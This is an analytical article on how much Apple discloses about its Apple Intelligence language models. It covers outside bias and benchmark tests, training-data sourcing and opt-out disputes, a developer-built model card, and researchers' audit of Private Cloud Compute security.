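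Models can summarize without inventing connections this often. Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, invented connections in only 6% of the same scenarios, and 59% of those inventions matched a stereotype. With 900 scenarios, the gap between 15% and 6% is far too large to be chance. The gap between 72% and 59% could be chance, because 6% of 900 is only about 54 inventions.

The study has two main weaknesses. First, its texts were artificial, and AppleInsider considers their ambiguous pronouns the study's biggest flaw because real messages may not contain them. The percentages therefore measure how the model handles ambiguous messages, not how often people receive them. Second, the researchers tested the model through their own app, built on Apple's developer framework. Apple's notification summaries use an adapter trained for that task and may do better or worse. The invented connections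 are still a serious fault, particularly because the people they concern will usually never see the summary. Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports a reply from Apple.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for the server model. The researchers repeated a Bloomberg experiment in which ChatGPT ranked equally qualified job candidates differently depending on the race their names suggested. Apple's model favored certain qualifications and résumé formats instead. When the researchers made the résumés identical except for the names, it answered that it could not choose between them. When they forced it to choose, it always picked the first candidate in the list.

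Always picking the first candidate is arbitrary, but it is not racial bias. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the model could still discriminate indirectly, for example by preferring schools that few members of some groups attend. Their result does not contradict the AI Forensics study, because the server model is larger and its task was easier in one respect. It could compare the résumés without guessing at missing information, whereas the on-device model made most of its errors by filling gaps in a text.

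## How much do the reports let an outsider check?

An engineer at another company could learn a lot about building a small language model from Apple's two reports, but the reports give much less information about how safe Apple's models are. The table covers the 2024 and 2025 models.

| Subject | What Apple published | What Apple withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The on-device model's dimensions (2024); the server model's parallel tracks (2025) | The server model's size |
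| Training text | Amounts, kinds of source, filtering methods | Names of its licensors and of most datasets |
| Training | Chips, methods, compression | How long the training took |
| Safety rules | The number of categories in the taxonomy, with examples | The full taxonomy, the policy for each feature, the graders' guidelines |
| Safety tests | Violation rates for 2024 | The test prompts, and any later rate |
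| Weights | A compressed copy of the on-device model, on users' devices | The server model's weights |

### The engineering

Apple gives enough detail about the 2024 on-device model for a reader to check some of the numbers against each other. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the model has 26 layers and represents each token as a list of 3,072 numbers. Its vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so the table that turns tokens into these lists should hold 49,000 × 3,072 numbers, or about 150 million. This matches Apple's figure of 0.15 billion. The rest of the network has 2.58 billion parameters, for a total of 2.73 billion, which Apple rounds up to 3 billion.

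Apple also explains that it made the model by training one with 6.4 billion parameters, removing the less useful parts, and training what was left partly to imitate a larger model's predictions. It describes two of its own post-training methods in enough detail for another lab to try them.

The server model is different, because Apple leaves out the one number a reader would need to work out its size. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. In the main stage of training in 2024, Apple used 6.3 trillion tokens and 8,192 chips, which ran at about 52% of their peak speed. The peak for this type of chip is 275 trillion operations a second, so together they performed about 1.17 × 10^18 a second. If the stage lasted t days, the number of parameters was about

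(1.17 × 10^18 × 86,400 × t) / (6 × 6.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.7 billion × t.

A month of training would mean about 80 billion parameters, and two months about 160 billion. Apple doesn't give t.

Within days of Apple's first announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), which estimated that the server model had 130 to 180 billion parameters. Two of the rival models in Apple's charts, DBRX and Mixtral, were mixture-of-experts models of about that size, and the firm thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence. It was confident that Apple's server model was also a mixture of experts. Six weeks later, Apple described both of its models as dense, meaning that each uses every parameter to process every token. The firm was therefore wrong about the design, and nobody outside Apple can check its estimate of the size.

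### What outside readers made of the results

Trail of Bits was favorable overall. It called Apple's June 2024 release incomplete but "quite good for a company as secretive as Apple", and praised Apple for paying people to compare answers, which is expensive and more informative than automatic scores.

It also found comparisons that favored Apple. In the summarization test, Apple's on-device model had an adapter trained for summarizing, while Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had none. The test reflects what users would get from each model as released, but it doesn't show that Apple's model was better, because a similar adapter might have helped Phi-3-mini just as much. The chart of harmful answers had a similar problem. Mistral had released its 7B model without any moderation mechanism, so beating its very high violation rate is weak evidence that Apple's safety work was good. Trail of Bits considered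 the other small rivals fair comparisons, since Microsoft and Google both claimed extensive safety work on theirs. Gemma-7B, the closest rival, is therefore a better comparison for judging Apple's lead than Mistral-7B.

Trail of Bits' third doubt was about compression. Apple had written in June 2024 that its compressed model achieved "the same accuracy as the uncompressed models". The firm thought this was misleading, because published results for other compression techniques showed some loss at that level of compression. In 2025 Apple released before-and-after scores, the kind of evidence the firm had wanted. They don't show whether the 2024 claim was accurate, because Apple compressed the 2025 model more heavily.

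Commentators judged the models' capability more harshly in 2025. Neowin's *Apple's AI models still trail behind OpenAI's GPT-4o despite latest update* argued that Apple had picked GPT-4o as a rival to make its results look decent, and that the gap would have been much wider against OpenAI's reasoning models or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder concluded that Apple was still catching up with Google and OpenAI.

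Both are probably right, but Apple did publish comparisons that it lost. Its server model did worse than GPT-4o and Qwen-3-235B, a large open model from China. Because Apple reports its losses, its reported wins deserve somewhat more trust, including the 2024 safety results.

### Where the training text came from

Apple describes its training text by kind: web pages that its crawler, Applebot, collected, along with licensed material, computer code and public datasets. It often gives precise quantities without naming sources. For instance, the training data for the 2024 models included 3 billion tokens of math questions and answers that Apple took from 20 websites it does not identify. Apple also does not name the publishers that sold it licenses.

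Website owners can opt out of AI training through robots.txt, a small file that gives crawlers instructions. According to Apple (2025), their pages can still appear in Siri and Spotlight search results. In June 2026, Apple repeated its promise to respect these opt-outs.

One objection is that the choice came too late. Apple introduced Applebot-Extended, the separate setting for AI training, in June 2024, the same month it announced its first models. By then Applebot had been collecting pages for search for years, and publishers who let it in had no reason to think they were also supplying text to train a language model. Opting out afterwards cannot remove a page from a model that Apple has already trained. This objection is somewhat weaker now that Apple has trained two more generations, because publishers had time to opt out before each. The Decoder raises a more lasting objection by questioning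 whether a publisher who does nothing has consented at all.

Publishers also have no way to check that Apple keeps the promise. They use Applebot-Extended only to specify what Apple may do with pages that Applebot has fetched. Applebot-Extended does not visit websites, so a publisher's records look the same whether or not Apple trains on those pages. And an opt-out does not stop Apple from finding the same article on a site that has copied it.

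Book authors face a harder version of this problem because robots.txt can't protect pirated copies. In September 2025 the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple in California, alleging that it had trained AI models on Books3, a collection of pirated books. Their complaint relied on OpenELM, a family of research models whose training datasets Apple had named, and alleged that Apple had probably used the same books for the models behind Apple Intelligence. Apple had said in July 2024 that OpenELM doesn't power any of its AI features. That statement only partly answers the allegation, because separate models can be trained on the same dataset.

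The case also suggests why Apple names so few datasets. It disclosed the datasets behind OpenELM, and that disclosure became evidence against it. This is a good reason from Apple's point of view, but authors have to guess whether the models people actually use were trained on their books.

### An outside rerun of Apple's benchmark

Dittmar and colleagues, who ran the résumé experiment, also tested the server model's knowledge. They sent it more than 40,000 requests in about 20 hours of testing, according to their conference slides. They ran the tests between December 2025 and early March 2026, and repeated some requests to confirm that Apple had not changed the model in the meantime.

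They tested the model in two ways on the English questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Apple had used in both reports. The first was 5-shot, the method Apple used in 2024, in which the model sees five sample questions with their answers before the real one. The model did noticeably worse than Apple had reported. In the second, the model saw no samples but reasoned step by step before answering, and its score was between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the leader on a public ranking, beat the two results by 16.7% and 22.8%.

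Dittmar and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the shortfall:

1. They and Apple may have used different versions of the MMLU questions.
2. They may have configured the model differently.
3. Apple may have worded its prompts in another way.
4. Apple may have tested a slightly different model, perhaps one tuned for the purpose, from the one on its servers.

They suspect that several of these apply and that the configuration matters most. That seems likely, because Apple built the server model to power particular features and offered no general way to query it. The fourth explanation would be the most embarrassing for Apple, but nothing in the results favors it. The score improved with step-by-step reasoning, which shows how much it depends on the method, and Apple did not state its method in 2025.

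The researchers also found weaknesses that don't show up in an average score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the model tended to give several answers at once to questions on biology and health. On engineering, physics and chemistry, it was more likely to produce garbled text, no answer at all or an endless loop of reasoning. Half of the loops took more than 22 seconds and gave the user no answer.

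MMLU is among the easiest AI tests to check because anyone can download the questions and answer key. Outsiders still could not explain why their result differed from Apple's. Apple has not published the questions or grading rules for its safety test, so outsiders cannot try to repeat it.

### The missing model card and the missing report

Apple has so far been less open about the 2026 models, even on engineering. In 2024 and 2025 it compared its models with those of other companies, but in June 2026 it compared the new models mainly with its own older ones. Graders preferred the new general server model on 64.7% of text prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%, which is a large improvement but doesn't show how the new model compares with ChatGPT. Apple also reported that overall satisfaction with the server model's responses rose by about 36%, without giving the starting level. It did not state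 how many chips or how much text it used for training.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple had not yet disclosed the input and output limits, benchmark results, or specific training data and methods of AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of the two on-device models. It describes all the 2026 models as distilled from Google's Gemini models, that is, trained on their output, but Apple had not specified which Gemini models. An outsider would therefore need to know what Google trained Gemini on, as well as what Apple collected itself, to know what shaped Apple's models.

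The technical report that Apple promised for the summer does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, almost three months after the models reached the public. Apple filed a new version of the 2024 report on May 27, 2026, nearly two years after the first version. The public listing gives no reason for the revision, and the file is the same size to the kilobyte, so the changes are probably minor.

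Simon wanted a model card for Core Advanced, the page a developer normally publishes to describe a model, and found in October 2026 that Apple had not published one. By his count, Apple's description of the model fits in three sentences. He built a card himself, relying on outside measurements because Apple's license forbids reverse engineering. He watched which parts of the files the Mac read, how much memory and power it used, and how the model answered. He labeled each line of the card as coming from Apple, his measurements, inference or someone else, and he published his scripts and data.

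He found that a comparable open model used about 15 gibibytes of memory, against 2.0 for Apple's models. On 20 math problems, Apple's model used about a third of the energy of the best open build he ran, but ranked last of four for accuracy. Twenty problems on one computer is a small test, but the result fits Apple's guide for developers, which lists basic math, code and logical reasoning as tasks to avoid with the model.

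This card is useful to someone deciding whether to build an app on the model. But outsiders can't learn from observing a Mac what text Apple trained on, or how often the model failed Apple's own safety tests. They can at least run their own safety tests, because any script on a Mac that supports Apple Intelligence can now send the model a prompt.

### The case for Apple

Apple has a reasonable argument for disclosing less about safety than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Those companies sell general chatbots and agents that might help someone break into a computer network or work with a dangerous virus, so the public has a strong interest in knowing what they can do. Apple's models mostly shorten emails and tidy up prose. They are unlikely to help anyone design a weapon, since Apple warns developers against using them even for basic math.

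Apple also has good reason to keep its current test prompts private. If it published them, other companies could train on them, and attackers would learn which tricks Apple already looks for.

The first argument is weaker than it was in 2024 because outside developers now choose some of the uses, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles much more than emails. The argument also covers only catastrophic harm. A false headline or a stereotyped summary hurts far fewer people than a virus would, but Apple Intelligence has hundreds of millions of users, and narrow features produced both failures. The second argument doesn't explain why Apple withholds its violation rates, which wouldn't help an attacker, or the list of categories in its taxonomy, which would help only a little.

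Apple's best defense is its record on privacy. Apple lets outsiders inspect the software that runs on Private Cloud Compute and gives researchers an environment in which to run it. Users' devices keep logs of which software handled their requests. In *11th June 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) was especially impressed by the technical enforcement of the privacy guarantees and the means of verifying them. Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), also praised the security design but cautioned that outside review would depend on how much code Apple released.

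Apple released only part of the code. Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers cannot compile it into the program Apple runs, so they have to study the finished program instead. Dittmar and colleagues did this and found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol, with some weaknesses. Each request carries a token that is supposed to work once, but the researchers could use the same token two to five times. A signature check in the published code was not active on the servers. Information attached to the tokens could also let someone work out which requests belong together, although Apple limits this risk by giving all the information needed to do so only to the server that handles the request. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

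They also found that the device decides whether to send a request to the cloud. It does not tell the user, and there was no setting to keep everything on the device. Users who care where their requests are processed have to rely on Apple's design, however well documented it is.

Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a formal audit document, contains management's assertions about the company's security and confidentiality controls from May 2025 to April 2026. It covers the system that sets up the Private Cloud Compute servers and does not cover what the models write.

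These checks have limits, but they worked. Apple published a specification, and outsiders compared the real system with it and found differences that Apple had to respond to. Apple could allow the same kind of check for safety by publishing its 2024 prompts and grading rules. The prompts are out of date, so this would give away little. Researchers could then run the prompts on the model in any recent Mac.
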